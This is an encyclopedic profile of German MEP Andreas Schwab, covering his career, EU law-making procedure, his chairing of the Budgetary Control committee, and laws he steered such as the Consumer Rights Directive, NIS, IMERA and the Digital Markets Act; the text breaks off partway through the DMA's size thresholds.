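# Andreas Schwab: career and work of a German member of the European Parliament

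## Who is Andreas Schwab, and what posts has he held?

Andreas Schwab is a German lawyer and politician who has sat in the European Parliament since 2004. He belongs to the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), Germany's main centre-right party, and through it to the EPP Group, the centre-right alliance that is the largest group in Parliament. Since early 2026 he has chaired the Committee on Budgetary Control (CONT), which checks how the EU spends its money. He made his name earlier through his work on the internal market, the common rules that let goods, services, capital and people move between member states. He is best known as Parliament's lead negotiator on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the 2022 law that sets rules of conduct for the largest digital platforms.

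### Training and early work

Andreas Schwab was born on 9 April 1973 and comes from Rottweil, a small town in the south-west of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. According to his CV, he studied law at the University of Freiburg and the Institut d'Études Politiques in Paris (Sciences Po), and took a master's degree in law (LL.M.) at the University of Wales.

Most of the dates come from the EPP Group's online profile, *Andreas SCHWAB*. He began his studies in 1993, passed the first German state examination in law in 1999 and finished his degree in Wales in 2000. He completed a doctorate in law in 2002 and passed the second state examination in 2003. In Germany, law students take the first examination at the end of their university course. They then spend about two years as trainees in courts, public offices and law firms before taking the second, which qualifies them to practise or to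 become judges. Schwab was a trainee at the court in Rottweil from 2001 to 2003 and finished his doctorate during that time.

Schwab studied at the University of Freiburg in Germany, according to his CV. Some English-language profiles, including the EPP Group's, give the university's name as "Fribourg", which is the French name for Freiburg but also the name of a Swiss city with its own law faculty. The EPP Group's profile has "Fribourg/Breisgau", which also indicates the German city, since the Breisgau is the region around Freiburg.

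According to the same profile, he worked at EnBW, the big energy company of Baden-Württemberg, in the unit that handled cooperation with the French utility EDF, then a major EnBW shareholder. The profile also mentions the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer and, in 2002, work as a junior lawyer specialising in public procurement and competition law. These were probably postings within his traineeship, since German trainees often spend a term at Speyer. Competition law later became one of his main subjects in Parliament. He had already won a "Young European of the Year" award in 1998 for his work on Franco-German relations.

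Schwab entered European politics through the state government. In 2002 and 2003 he worked in a small staff unit that advised the state's premier, Erwin Teufel, on the European Convention, where Teufel represented the German states. The Convention was an assembly of national and European politicians who drafted a constitution for the EU. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, but governments moved much of its content into the Treaty of Lisbon, which has applied since December 2009. That treaty gave Parliament an equal say with the national governments in most areas of law-making.

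From 2003 to 2004 Schwab was a junior civil servant in the state's Ministry of Culture, Youth and Sport, which runs the schools. He was personal aide to the minister, Annette Schavan, who later became federal education minister. He became a lawyer in 2004 and won a seat in the European Parliament that June, aged 31.

### Elections and party posts

In European elections, German voters choose a party list rather than a person, and they cannot change the order of the names. Parties may put up one list for the whole country or separate lists for the states. The CDU uses state lists, and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, stands only in Bavaria. The electoral authorities work out how many seats the CDU has won nationally, then divide them among its state lists according to the votes each list received. A candidate's chances therefore depend heavily on the list position that party delegates give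 them months before the vote.

In Baden-Württemberg the CDU uses those places to spread its members across the state. Thorsten Frei, a member of the German federal parliament and local CDU chair, said at a party gathering in July 2024 that the state lists give each of the four administrative districts a member of the European Parliament, and that Schwab is the member for the district of Freiburg. NRWZ's *Andreas Schwab* (2024), a press release printed by the local paper, reports his remarks. The party has to order the names on its list to get this result. The release also mentions Schwab's substitute candidate, Alexandra Sauter. German law lets a party name a substitute for each candidate on its list, and the substitute takes the seat if the member leaves.

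Schwab was re-elected in 2009, 2014, 2019 and 2024. He has chaired CDU Südbaden, the CDU's district association for South Baden, since 2017, and his CV still listed the post in July 2025. The EPP Group's profile lists him only as a member of the association's board, but that entry probably dates from his first years in Parliament, since the biography there stops in 2004.

The July 2025 CV lists him as deputy chair of the CDU/CSU group in Brussels (the German delegation within the EPP Group) and as a member of the EPP Group's board. The board seat comes with his committee role. According to the EPP Group's *Vademecum of the Members*, a handbook for its politicians, the board (the "Bureau") takes the group's strategic decisions and includes every EPP member who chairs a standing committee or leads the group's work in one.

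His unpaid posts are mostly regional. He chairs the friends' association of a boys' choir in Rottweil, sits on the board of the Franco-German Institute in Ludwigsburg, and advises the University of Freiburg and a hospice foundation. He also teaches law at the University of Düsseldorf and has continued to work as a lawyer outside Parliament.

### How an EU law comes about, and who does what

Schwab's influence has come mostly from roles inside Parliament's committees, and these make sense only against the procedure that they serve.

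The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. Both Parliament, whose 720 members are directly elected by EU citizens, and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, must agree to it. In Parliament, the proposal goes to the committee responsible for the subject, which for most internal market law is the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO).

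The political groups in the committee then decide who gets the file. Each group has points in proportion to its size and uses them to bid for the reports it wants. The winning group names the **rapporteur**, the member who drafts Parliament's position as changes to the Commission's text and later leads its negotiations. Every other group can name a **shadow rapporteur**, who follows the file and negotiates the wording with the rapporteur. Committee members add amendments, often several hundred. The rapporteur and the shadows try to combine these into compromises that a majority can support, and the committee votes. Other committees with an interest in the subject can send an opinion, for which they appoint their own rapporteurs.

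A rapporteur has to build a majority, but does not need to agree with it on every point. One who ignores the shadow rapporteurs risks losing the committee vote, or winning it narrowly and then negotiating on behalf of a divided Parliament.

Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, they meet with the Commission in a **trilogue**. The rapporteur speaks for Parliament, with the shadow rapporteurs present, and the country holding the Council's rotating presidency speaks for the governments. They work through a table with columns for the Commission's text, Parliament's version, the Council's version and the compromise. Other members depend on reports from those who attend. In April 2026, for example, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP Group, briefed IMCO after the first trilogue on changes to the EU's rules for artificial intelligence. *Commission du marché intérieur et de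 la protection des consommateurs*, the committee's European Parliament news page, covered the meeting.

A deal reached in trilogue is provisional until the full Parliament and the Council approve it, but they rarely reopen the text. If the two sides cannot agree at this first reading, the law goes to a second reading, where Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 votes, to amend or reject the Council's version. If they still disagree, the law goes to a conciliation committee, though most laws never get that far.

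The result is usually a regulation, which applies directly across the EU, or a directive, which sets a goal that each member state must write into its own law. Directives take longer and leave room for national differences.

The **group coordinator** has a broader job than either kind of rapporteur. Each group has one coordinator per committee, who takes part in the bidding for reports and has a large say in which colleague gets a file. According to Agence Europe's *EPP Group in European Parliament elects its coordinators for parliamentary committees* (July 2024), EPP coordinators chair the group's members in the committee, build agreement among them, negotiate with the other groups and act as spokespeople. While a rapporteur shapes one law, a coordinator has a hand in everything that passes through the committee, including laws that carry somebody else's name.

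Schwab held this post in IMCO for years. He was the EPP's coordinator there by July 2019, when Agence Europe's *Updated list of political group coordinators in European Parliament’s parliamentary committees* included him. In October 2021, while he was negotiating the DMA, Table.Media's *Andreas Schwab* (2021), a profile from a German news service for professionals, called him the group's spokesman in the committee. His July 2025 CV still used the equivalent German title, spokesman on the internal market.

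He has probably given up the coordinator's post since. In July 2026 the EPP Group listed him as an ordinary member of IMCO and showed no post for him within the group. This evidence is weak, because the coordinator's post belongs to the group and not to Parliament, and a profile can easily omit it. But a committee chair has little time to run the group's work in a second committee, so a handover in early 2026 would make sense.

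### Delegations and a table of posts

Besides its committees, Parliament has 48 standing delegations for contact with other parliaments. Schwab chaired the one for Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and the European Economic Area (EEA). The EEA extends the internal market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which apply most of its rules without a vote on them. According to the S&D Group, Parliament's Social Democrats, the delegation oversees how the EEA agreement works and meets members of the partner parliaments to adopt joint resolutions. The post suited Schwab, an internal market specialist whose home district borders Switzerland. On 25 February 2026 he also led a meeting with Norwegian parliamentarians on security, climate and infrastructure in the Arctic, according to the European Parliament's *DEEA meets Norwegian Parliament Delegation for Arctic Cooperation*.

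According to the European Parliament, the Conference of Delegation Chairs elected Schwab as its chair on 21 January 2025, and Gabriel Mato of Spain succeeded him on 29 April 2026.

Schwab seems to have handed over the delegation's chair in spring 2026, at about the time he left the Conference of Delegation Chairs. In April, his official European Parliament member page, *Andreas SCHWAB*, listed him as chair, and in July the EPP Group listed him as a member. Both listings are most likely right for their dates. The July listing includes his seat in the Conference of Committee Chairs, which he holds through CONT, but none in the Conference of Delegation Chairs, where he would still sit if he led a delegation.

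The table lists his main posts in Parliament. Where a start or end date is uncertain, it gives dates on which he is known to have held the post.

| Post | When |
| --- | --- |
| Member of the European Parliament | since 2004 |
| EPP coordinator, IMCO | by July 2019, until at least July 2025 |
| Member, IMCO | still in July 2026 |
| Substitute member, Economic and Monetary Affairs | July 2025 and July 2026 |
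| Chair, delegation for Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and the EEA | by January 2025, until spring 2026; then member |
| Chair, Conference of Delegation Chairs | 21 January 2025 to April 2026 |
| Chair, CONT | since early 2026 |
| Member, delegation for Brazil | July 2026 |
| Substitute member, Euro-Latin American Parliamentary Assembly | July 2026 |

### Chair of the Committee on Budgetary Control

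Schwab got his present post through a chain of vacancies among the German Christian Democrats. It began with Daniel Caspary, the leader of the CDU/CSU group, whom Germany nominated to the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's accounts. Caspary had a lot of support at his hearing in Parliament's Committee on Budgetary Control, according to Table.Media's *European Court of Auditors* (2025). The full Parliament backed his nomination by 411 votes to 206 on 25 November 2025 (European Parliament, *Partial renewal of Members of the Court of Auditors*, 2025).

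That left the group without a leader. On 10 December its members chose Niclas Herbst, then chair of CONT, who beat Christine Schneider by 15 votes to 13 in a second round, as Table.Media's *CDU/CSU group in the European Parliament* (2025) reported. Herbst gave up the CONT chair because of his new job. On 27 January 2026 Table.Media's *Committee on Budgetary Control* (2026) named Schwab as the intended successor, and he was in office by April.

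One CDU politician followed another as chair of CONT because the EPP was entitled to the post and kept it with its German members. Parliament's groups share out the committee chairs by the D'Hondt method, which divides each group's seats by one, two, three and so on and lets the groups pick in order of the results, highest first. After the 2024 election the EPP had 188 seats and the Social Democrats 136, so the EPP chose first and the Social Democrats second. The EPP also chose third, because half of 188 is 94, which was more than any remaining group had. The committee's own vote is often a formality. In July 2024, for example, the group entitled to chair the environment committee put up one candidate, and the committee elected him by acclamation (Agence Europe, *For new Chair of European Parliament Committee, Antonio Decaro*).

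The chair runs the meetings, represents the committee and signs its letters, but does not speak for the EPP on budgetary control. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member, does that job, and the EPP Group's *The week ahead* (2026) still named him as the group's spokesman on the subject in May 2026. Schwab's new role therefore differs from his old one in IMCO, where his task was to push the group's line.

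CONT's largest regular task is the **discharge**, Parliament's yearly verdict on how the Commission and the other EU bodies have spent their money. It runs well over a year behind the spending. For the 2024 budget it went roughly like this:

1. The Commission closed the accounts for 2024 and submitted them in final form in the summer of 2025.
2. The Court of Auditors published its annual report that autumn, with an opinion on whether the accounts were reliable and an estimate of the share of spending that broke the rules.
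3. CONT sent written questions to commissioners and heads of EU bodies and questioned them at hearings over the autumn and winter. Its rapporteurs drafted a report for each body or set of bodies.
4. The Council gave its recommendation early in 2026.
5. CONT voted on the drafts and the amendments, and the full Parliament decided in the spring. It can grant discharge, postpone it and ask for improvements, or refuse it.

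On 2 March 2026 alone, according to the European Parliament's *Vote on 2024 Discharge* (2026), the committee voted on the spending of Parliament, the Council, the Court of Justice, the Court of Auditors, the EU's diplomatic service and other bodies. It also voted on a dozen joint undertakings, mostly partnerships that fund research in fields such as computer chips, hydrogen and rail.

Refusing discharge has no automatic legal effect. Parliament has refused it to the Council year after year, in a long dispute over whether the Council must answer Parliament's questions, and the Council has carried on as before. But a refusal can have a much greater political effect. In December 1998 Parliament refused to discharge the Commission for its 1996 budget, and three months later the whole Commission resigned over a report on fraud and mismanagement. In most years, the committee's leverage comes from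 the demands it attaches to a discharge, which the Commission has to report back on.

CONT also vets every nominee to the Court of Auditors. The candidate sends a CV, answers a questionnaire and appears at a hearing. The committee then votes, followed by the full Parliament. Parliament's vote is advisory, and the Council makes the appointment. On 14 July 2026 the committee backed Gerald Loacker, a former member of Austria's parliament. The full Parliament backed him in September by 331 votes to 282, a much thinner majority than Caspary's, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs okay Austria's Court of Auditors nominee* (2026) reported.

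Schwab's most visible action as chair so far concerns Spain. In May 2026 he and Daniel Freund, a German Green and rapporteur, wrote to Piotr Serafin, the commissioner responsible for the budget and the fight against fraud. They asked him to investigate whether billions of euros from the EU's recovery fund had gone astray in Spain, according to Table.Media's *RRF funds in Spain* (2026). The fund, formally the Recovery and Resilience Facility, dates from the pandemic. It pays governments when they reach agreed milestones, such as passing a reform, rather than reimbursing them for particular expenses. This speeds up payment but makes it hard to trace a given euro to its final use.

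The committee had been working on that weakness before the letter. The European Parliament's *Votes*, its register of CONT's decisions, lists a vote on 5 February 2026 on the control and traceability of such performance-based funds, and another on 5 March on an opinion about the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission wants to pay out much more of that budget by the same method, so Spain is an early test of a model that may soon apply to far larger sums. In March the committee also heard the Court of Auditors on a proposed system for tracking spending and results, according to the European Parliament's *Haushaltskontrollausschuss*.

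Schwab may not have long to pursue it as chair. Committees last elected their chairs in July 2024, for terms of two and a half years according to the European Parliament, and he is serving out the rest of Herbst's term. The post comes up for renewal around January 2027. By then the committee will be midway through its review of the 2025 budget, the first discharge he has led from the start, and the votes will follow in the spring.

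## Which EU laws did he steer, apart from the Digital Markets Act?

Schwab has been rapporteur for laws on product safety, consumer rights, cybersecurity, competition and crisis management. In his first term he steered a recast of the Machinery Directive (2006), which sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. A new regulation will replace it in January 2027. He later steered a 2009 vehicle safety regulation that made electronic stability control compulsory in new cars and automatic emergency braking compulsory in most heavy lorries. A stricter regulation replaced it in July 2022.

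### The Consumer Rights Directive

His first big political fight was over the EU's rules for shopping. EU law then set only minimum standards for purchases made online, by phone or at the front door. Buyers had at least seven days to change their minds, but each government could give them longer, so a shop that sold across the EU had to deal with many different sets of rules. In October 2008 the Commission proposed a single standard that no state could exceed, an approach called full or maximum harmonisation. Sellers would have gained, as would shoppers in countries with weak rules, but shoppers in countries with strong rules would have lost rights.

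Schwab favoured a single standard, but by June 2010 he was proposing a compromise, according to Agence Europe's *Andreas Schwab, rapporteur on “consumer rights” directive, says flexibility is required* (2010). Under this compromise, each state could keep its own law on the most disputed subjects (late delivery, faulty goods and unfair contract terms) if it told the Commission about the law and could show that it was necessary, proportionate and effective.

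France wanted to keep its rules on hidden defects, which let buyers complain after the proposed two-year guarantee had run out. Schwab doubted the rules helped buyers much, since they have to prove the defect existed at the time of purchase. The Social Democrats and the European consumer organisation BEUC opposed full harmonisation more generally. According to its Brussels office, AK Europa, the Austrian Chamber of Labour thought Schwab's draft had moved well away from the Commission's text but still had some problems.

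On 1 February 2011, IMCO backed the mixed approach by 22 votes to 16, with one abstention, according to *Consumer rights* (2011), a summary in the European Parliament's database for tracking EU laws. The Social Democrats and Greens had wanted minimum standards throughout, while the EPP and the Liberals had wanted general harmonisation with exceptions. BEUC welcomed the result as a move in the right direction in *Consumer Rights Directive ‘under repair’ in European Parliament* (2011).

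In March, Schwab took 215 committee amendments to the full Parliament, where members tabled another 49, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011). Parliament adopted its amendments but put off the final vote, which left Schwab free to negotiate. The Council wanted to limit the law to online sales, but Parliament insisted that it cover almost all sales.

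The negotiators reached a deal in June, and Parliament approved it on 23 June 2011 by 615 votes to 16, with 21 abstentions (European Commission, 2011). According to Agence Europe's *Consumer rights directive ready for adoption* (2011), Evelyne Gebhardt, a German Social Democrat, supported the result but complained that settling such a complex law at first reading deprived citizens of transparency. The trilogues were closed to the public, although Parliament had voted publicly on its opening position three months earlier.

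The final directive sets one standard for the information that sellers must give and for the right to withdraw from distance and doorstep sales. It leaves out most of the proposed rules on faulty goods and unfair terms. The older minimum standards stayed in force in those areas, and governments with stricter rules had to report them to the Commission, much as Schwab had suggested in 2010. Parliament had voted to let online buyers demand delivery to another member state, at their own expense, wherever this was technically feasible, but the final law does not include this right.

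The right of withdrawal is the part that most shoppers know. Suppose a woman in Lyon orders a coat from a German website, and it arrives on 1 June 2026:

1. She has until the end of 15 June, 14 days after delivery, to tell the seller that she is withdrawing. She does not have to give a reason.
2. If she writes to the seller on 10 June, she must send the coat back by 24 June.
3. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge by 24 June too, but can wait until the coat arrives or she proves that she has posted it.
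4. She pays for the return postage, unless the seller has agreed to pay or failed to tell her that she would have to.

If the website never mentioned her right to withdraw, Article 10 of the directive, *Omission of information on the right of withdrawal*, gives her 12 extra months, until 15 June 2027. The seller can shorten this period by correcting the mistake. If the information reaches her on 1 October 2026, her last day is 15 October. She also owes nothing for any wear to the coat in the meantime, because the seller didn't tell her about the right.

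This rule can be costly for small firms. Schwab told Parliament in 2011 that his group had won safeguards for craft services, and the directive does have an exception for urgent repairs that a customer specifically requests. But in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a customer who withdrew after a German electrician had rewired the customer's house owed nothing, because the electrician had not mentioned the right of withdrawal.

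The single standard also weakened German consumers' right to withdraw. Under earlier German law, this right did not expire if the seller had failed to explain it properly. The directive replaced this rule with the 12-month limit, even though Parliament's amendments would have let member states keep longer limits.

The Consumer Rights Directive has applied since June 2014. A 2019 law extended it to many digital services that people receive in exchange for personal data, and since June 2026 online sellers have had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. In 2019 the EU also revisited its rules on faulty goods, harmonising most of the rules on remedies but letting member states keep guarantees longer than two years.

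### The Network and Information Security Directive

In February 2013 the Commission proposed the NIS Directive, the EU's first general law on cybersecurity. At the time, telecoms companies had to report serious security breaches, but most power companies, hospitals and banks had no such duty under EU law. Some governments had well-equipped teams for responding to attacks and others had very little, and an attack could spread easily from one country to another.

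The main dispute was over whom the law should cover. The Commission wanted to include public administrations and a broad range of internet companies, such as social networks, app stores and payment services. In March 2014, on the basis of Schwab's report, Parliament voted by 521 to 22, with 25 abstentions, to remove both groups and concentrate on critical infrastructure. The argument for a narrow law was that the failure of a social network is much less serious than the failure of a power grid. The argument against it was that hospitals and banks increasingly depend on internet services, especially cloud computing, so excluding those services would leave a gap in their security.

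The compromise, agreed in December 2015, created two regimes. The first covered operators of essential services in energy, transport, banking, financial markets, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Each government identified the operators in its own country. They had to take security measures suited to their risks and report without undue delay any incident that significantly disrupted their service. Authorities judged how significant a disruption was by the number of users affected, its length and the area it covered. The second regime placed lighter duties on online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services, and authorities could act against them only once they had evidence of a breach. The compromise did not cover public administrations as such, as Parliament had wanted, or social networks.

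Parliament approved the directive at second reading on 6 July 2016, without changing the text agreed with the Council. Governments had until May 2018 to write it into national law.

The directive's great weakness was that it left each government to identify its own operators. In 2019 the Commission reported that the number of operators ranged from 20 in one country to 10,897 in Finland. Finland's total was so high mostly because it had counted many healthcare providers. The Commission later complained that some major hospitals in one country had no duties under the directive, while in another almost every healthcare provider did. Schwab was not solely responsible for this unevenness, since governments had insisted on identifying operators themselves, but Parliament had accepted that in the final deal.

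The NIS2 Directive replaced the first law in October 2024. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch Liberal, steered it through Parliament. The directive generally covers every medium-sized and large organisation in 18 sectors, so governments have much less choice about which ones to include. It also covers central public administrations and social networks, both of which Parliament had struck from the draft of the first law in 2014. An organisation must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Countries still apply the directive unevenly, partly because so many were late to write it into national law. In November 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025.

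### Competition law and the professions

Schwab also steered two competition directives through the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs, where he is a substitute member. The Commission and the Council had long been responsible for competition law. The earlier directive, Directive 2014/104/EU on damages, was the first antitrust law on which Parliament had an equal say.

The law deals with the victims of cartels, which are secret agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up markets. An authority can fine a cartel, but the fine goes into public funds, not to the customers who overpaid. These customers had a right to compensation in theory, but few sued because the evidence was in the companies' files and each country had different rules.

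Take a haulage firm that bought lorries from members of a cartel. Under the directive, its case becomes easier in several ways:

- A final decision by the national competition authority is proof of the infringement in that country's courts. In other countries it is at least initial evidence. The Commission had wanted it to be binding everywhere.
- The court presumes that the cartel caused harm, unless the companies can show otherwise, and it can estimate the amount if exact figures are too hard to obtain.
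- The court can order the companies to hand over relevant documents.
- The firm can normally claim its whole loss from any one member of the cartel, and has at least five years to sue.

The companies can still argue that the haulier passed the extra cost on to its own customers, but they have to prove it.

Authorities and businesses worried that these rules would discourage confessions. Authorities discover many cartels through leniency programmes, which waive the fine for the first company to confess. If victims could use the confession in court, companies might stay silent. The directive therefore bars courts from ever ordering the disclosure of leniency statements. Critics objected that this hides the best evidence from victims. The Court of Justice had preferred to let judges weigh the interests case by case. The bar covers only the statement itself, so invoices, emails and other documents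 that already existed remain available.

Consumer groups complained instead that the directive does not require governments to allow group actions, even though someone who has overpaid by a few euros will not sue alone. The Commission responded with a non-binding recommendation on collective claims.

Parliament approved the directive on 17 April 2014. Its biggest test has been the lorry makers' cartel. The Commission imposed fines of €2.9 billion over the cartel in 2016, and thousands of damages claims have since followed across Europe. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the directive's five-year time limit for bringing claims could apply to one of these, although the cartel had ended in 2011, but that the presumption that cartels cause harm could not, because the cartel predated it.

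The second directive, 2019/1, concerns the national competition authorities. It is called "ECN+" after the European Competition Network, in which they work with the Commission. National authorities take about 85% of the decisions that enforce the EU's antitrust rules, but some lacked staff, independence or basic powers. Companies could also exploit gaps in national law. In Germany, sausage makers escaped more than €200 million in cartel fines by restructuring so that the companies that owed the fines no longer existed.

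ECN+ guarantees the independence of national competition authorities and lets them inspect business premises, search phones and computers and, with a judge's permission, enter private homes. The maximum fine must be at least 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and authorities can also fine parent companies and successors. They can order a company to stop a practice while they investigate, but only if it threatens serious and irreparable harm to competition. That is a strict test in fast-moving digital markets, and the Commission promised to study whether it could make such orders easier. Parliament approved the directive, which remains in force, on 14 November 2018. Governments had until February 2021 to apply it, and several were late.

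Earlier in 2018, Schwab had steered a directive on regulated professions, such as architects and pharmacists. The directive requires governments to test whether new restrictions on who may practise are proportionate before adopting them. Medical associations wanted an exemption for health professions but did not get one. However, governments must take account of the need for a high level of health protection in the test.

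### The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

In spring 2020, governments closed borders and restricted exports of masks and other protective equipment, sometimes to other EU countries. The Commission lost several weeks because it had no plan for such a crisis and often did not know which national authority to call. In September 2022 it proposed a Single Market Emergency Instrument, which Parliament later renamed the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (IMERA).

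The Commission wanted to keep borders open and to intervene in production and supply. Most objections were to the intervention. BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, called it disproportionate and wanted a law that only protected free movement, as Ragonnaud (2024) explains in *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (IMERA)*, a briefing from Parliament's research service. Car-parts suppliers doubted that governments had the experience to manage supply chains. Trade unions feared that a government could treat a strike as a crisis.

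Parliament's internal market committee (IMCO) passed Schwab's report on the Single Market Emergency Instrument by 31 votes to 8, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe. The full Parliament backed it on 13 September 2023 by 476 to 121, with 51 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament adopts Andreas Schwab’s report introducing emergency instrument on single market*). By then the Council had decided to remove the Commission's power to force governments to build up reserves, according to a Council statement in the Mediterranean Observer's *Single Market Emergency Instrument*.

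Parliament concentrated on free movement. It wanted "fast lanes" at borders for essential goods and workers, and a trilogue in December 2023 failed mainly over this demand. Stieffatre reported in *Provisional agreement between European Parliament and EU Council* that the negotiators agreed on 1 February 2024 to make fast lanes voluntary, which Parliament had not wanted. The table compares the Commission's draft with the final law.

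| Subject | Commission's draft, 2022 | Final law, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who activates the first alert stage | The Commission | The Council, on the Commission's proposal |
| Strategic reserves | The Commission could set targets for each state | No provision |
| Priority orders for scarce goods | The Commission could force a company to accept | The company can refuse |
| Requests for company information | Fines for failing to answer a compulsory request | The company must answer or explain why it cannot; no fines |
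| National restrictions on movement | The Commission could order a government to drop them | No such power in the act; governments report some restrictions after adopting them |

IMERA has three stages, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2747 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets out in detail.

**Contingency planning** applies all the time. Governments warn each other of serious disruptions, and the Commission trains officials and runs a stress test at least every two years. The Commission also chairs a board of national representatives that meets at least three times a year. Parliament has an observer on the board but no vote.

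If a threat could grow into an emergency within six months, the Council can activate **vigilance mode** for up to six months and then extend it. The Council lists the critical goods and services at risk. National authorities then monitor their supply chains and ask companies for information, but companies can refuse. Governments can also ask the Commission to buy goods for them jointly.

**Emergency mode** is for a crisis that severely disrupts free movement or, in certain cases, supply chains. The Council also activates this mode for up to six months at a time. Governments may not ban exports of crisis-relevant goods to other EU countries, discriminate by nationality or stop people from returning home. They also may not stop workers from crossing a border to their jobs if people can travel freely within the country.

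If the Council has also listed crisis-relevant goods and services, the Commission gets further powers. In a shortage of respirator masks, for example, it could ask manufacturers about their stocks and planned output, speed up product approvals and ask a manufacturer to put an order for masks ahead of its other work. A manufacturer that agreed would get a fair price and would not be liable for the other contracts it had to break. If it then failed to deliver, intentionally or through gross negligence, the Commission could fine it up to €100,000, or €25,000 for a small or medium-sized firm.

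The act excludes medicines, medical devices, computer chips, energy, financial services and defence products, mostly because other laws cover them. But the bans on closing borders still protect trade in medicines and medical devices during an emergency.

These changes addressed many of the objections. The deal weakened the Commission's plan after businesses raised concerns about broken contracts and trade secrets, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The unions got an explicit guarantee of the right to strike, but the Austrian Chamber of Labour still thought the act had weaknesses that would harm employees.

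Schwab told IMCO on 13 February 2024 that "we have not been able to fulfil our ambitions" on essential goods and strategic reserves, according to Stieffatre's *Disappointed but determined, MEPs call for further work on emergency instrument*. He also complained that stress tests would be voluntary. In the final text they are only partly voluntary, since the Commission must run them but companies can choose whether to take part. He was pleased with the bans on restricting movement and with the duty to report restrictions, although that duty covers only restrictions on people, and only where no other EU law already requires a report.

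Parliament gave its final approval on 24 April 2024 by 408 votes to 63, with 153 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Single Market emergency instrument* (2024). Votes against had halved since September, and abstentions had tripled. Parliament's negotiators had worried that the many conditions for activating the act would leave it with little practical use.

IMERA has applied since 29 May 2026. Paulic reported in *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force* that the Commission had called the board's first formal meeting for 4 June, and that the agenda included how the situation in the Middle East was affecting supply chains. The Commission must evaluate the act by November 2029, which would be the next natural occasion to reconsider reserves.

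## What was his part in the Digital Markets Act, and how has it worked?

Schwab became Parliament's rapporteur for the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in early 2021 and led its negotiations until the law passed in 2022. By then he had been pressing for tougher treatment of the largest platforms for over six years.

### The 2014 resolution

In November 2014 the Commission was four years into an antitrust investigation of Google, which handled about nine in ten searches in Europe. Rivals complained that Google placed its own services above theirs. In the motion *Supporting consumer rights in the digital single market*, Schwab, von Thun und Hohenstein and colleagues (2014) asked the Commission to consider "unbundling search engines from other commercial services" as one possible long-term remedy. Schwab was listed first among the 15 EPP members who signed the motion, which they tabled jointly with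 the Social Democrats.

The motion also covered topics such as roaming charges, net neutrality and cloud computing, and did not name Google. It warned that search engines could become "gatekeepers", later a legal term in the DMA, and called for unbiased and transparent rankings.

Schwab presented the plan with Ramon Tremosa, a Spanish Liberal. Tremosa gave the example of a traveller who searches for a flight and sees a large box of Google's own results, with competitors underneath. Schwab worried that a gatekeeper that promotes its own services can make it very hard for others to compete, according to EU Reporter's *MEPs Schwab and Tremosa on separating internet search engines from commercial activities*. He also accused the Commission of inconsistency for treating search engines as critical infrastructure in cybersecurity law but not as an essential facility in competition law. This argument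 was a little awkward for him because eight months earlier, with his report on the NIS Directive, he had persuaded Parliament to take internet companies out of the cybersecurity law.

Parliament adopted the resolution on 27 November by 384 votes to 174, with 56 abstentions, according to Wired-Gov's *MEPs zero in on internet search companies and clouds* (2014). (Parliament's online summary lists 74 votes against, probably a typo for 174.) The adopted text kept the passage on unbundling word for word. Tremosa's group, the Liberals, did not support the resolution. Its deputy leader, Sophie in 't Veld, said Parliament should not interfere in how individual businesses organise themselves, according to Agence Europe's *Google dossier takes over single market debate* (2014).

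The vote had no legal force. Parliament cannot break up a company (Foo, 2014, *EU lawmakers to vote on Google break-up motion on Thursday*), and only the Commission could act on the request. Günther Oettinger, the German commissioner for the digital economy, had already said that there would be no break-up during his term. The Commission never proposed to split off the search engine, although in June 2023 it took the preliminary view that Google should have to sell part of its advertising technology business.

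### His work for a law firm

The resolution drew attention to Schwab's second job as "of counsel", a kind of outside adviser, at the German law firm CMS Hasche Sigle. He had reportedly held the post since 2009. His declaration of financial interests from February 2009 lists work as a lawyer, which is consistent with such a post but does not confirm when it began.

The New York Times reported in November 2014 that the firm had represented German publishing interests, as quoted in The Loop's *EU legislator who introduced Google breakup bill has ties to other side* (2014). One client was the association of German magazine publishers, which had complained to the Commission about Google. LawFuel's *EU Member Wanting Google Breakup Tied to Law Firm With Same Interests* reports that a partner at the firm had also informally advised the German justice minister on a law to help publishers charge for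 excerpts of their articles. EU rules allowed MEPs to work for a law firm if they disclosed it, but the US Congress bars its members from doing so.

Schwab replied that he had not discussed the resolution with the firm and had followed all the transparency rules. In an interview with Bloomberg, reprinted by Azernews as *Google-bashing not on agenda, EU lawmaker says ahead of vote*, he said that there was "no conflict of interest whatsoever" and that he had never worked on the Google case or any other specific mandate for the firm. CMS Hasche Sigle said that it had no role in the Google case. The reports show that his firm had a client who stood to gain from the resolution, but not that he acted for that client.

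### How the DMA works

The Google investigation showed why many politicians wanted a different kind of law. The Commission opened it in 2010, fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 and had to defend the decision in court until September 2024. In an ordinary antitrust case, the Commission must define a market, prove that the company dominates it and show how its conduct harms competition. Under the DMA, a company that meets certain size thresholds must follow a fixed list of rules from the start.

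1. **The service.** The law covers ten types of "core platform service": marketplaces and app stores (which count as one type), search engines, social networks, video-sharing sites, messaging apps, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising.
2. **The size test.** The company must have had a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must offer the service in at least three member states. The service itself needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, three years in a row.
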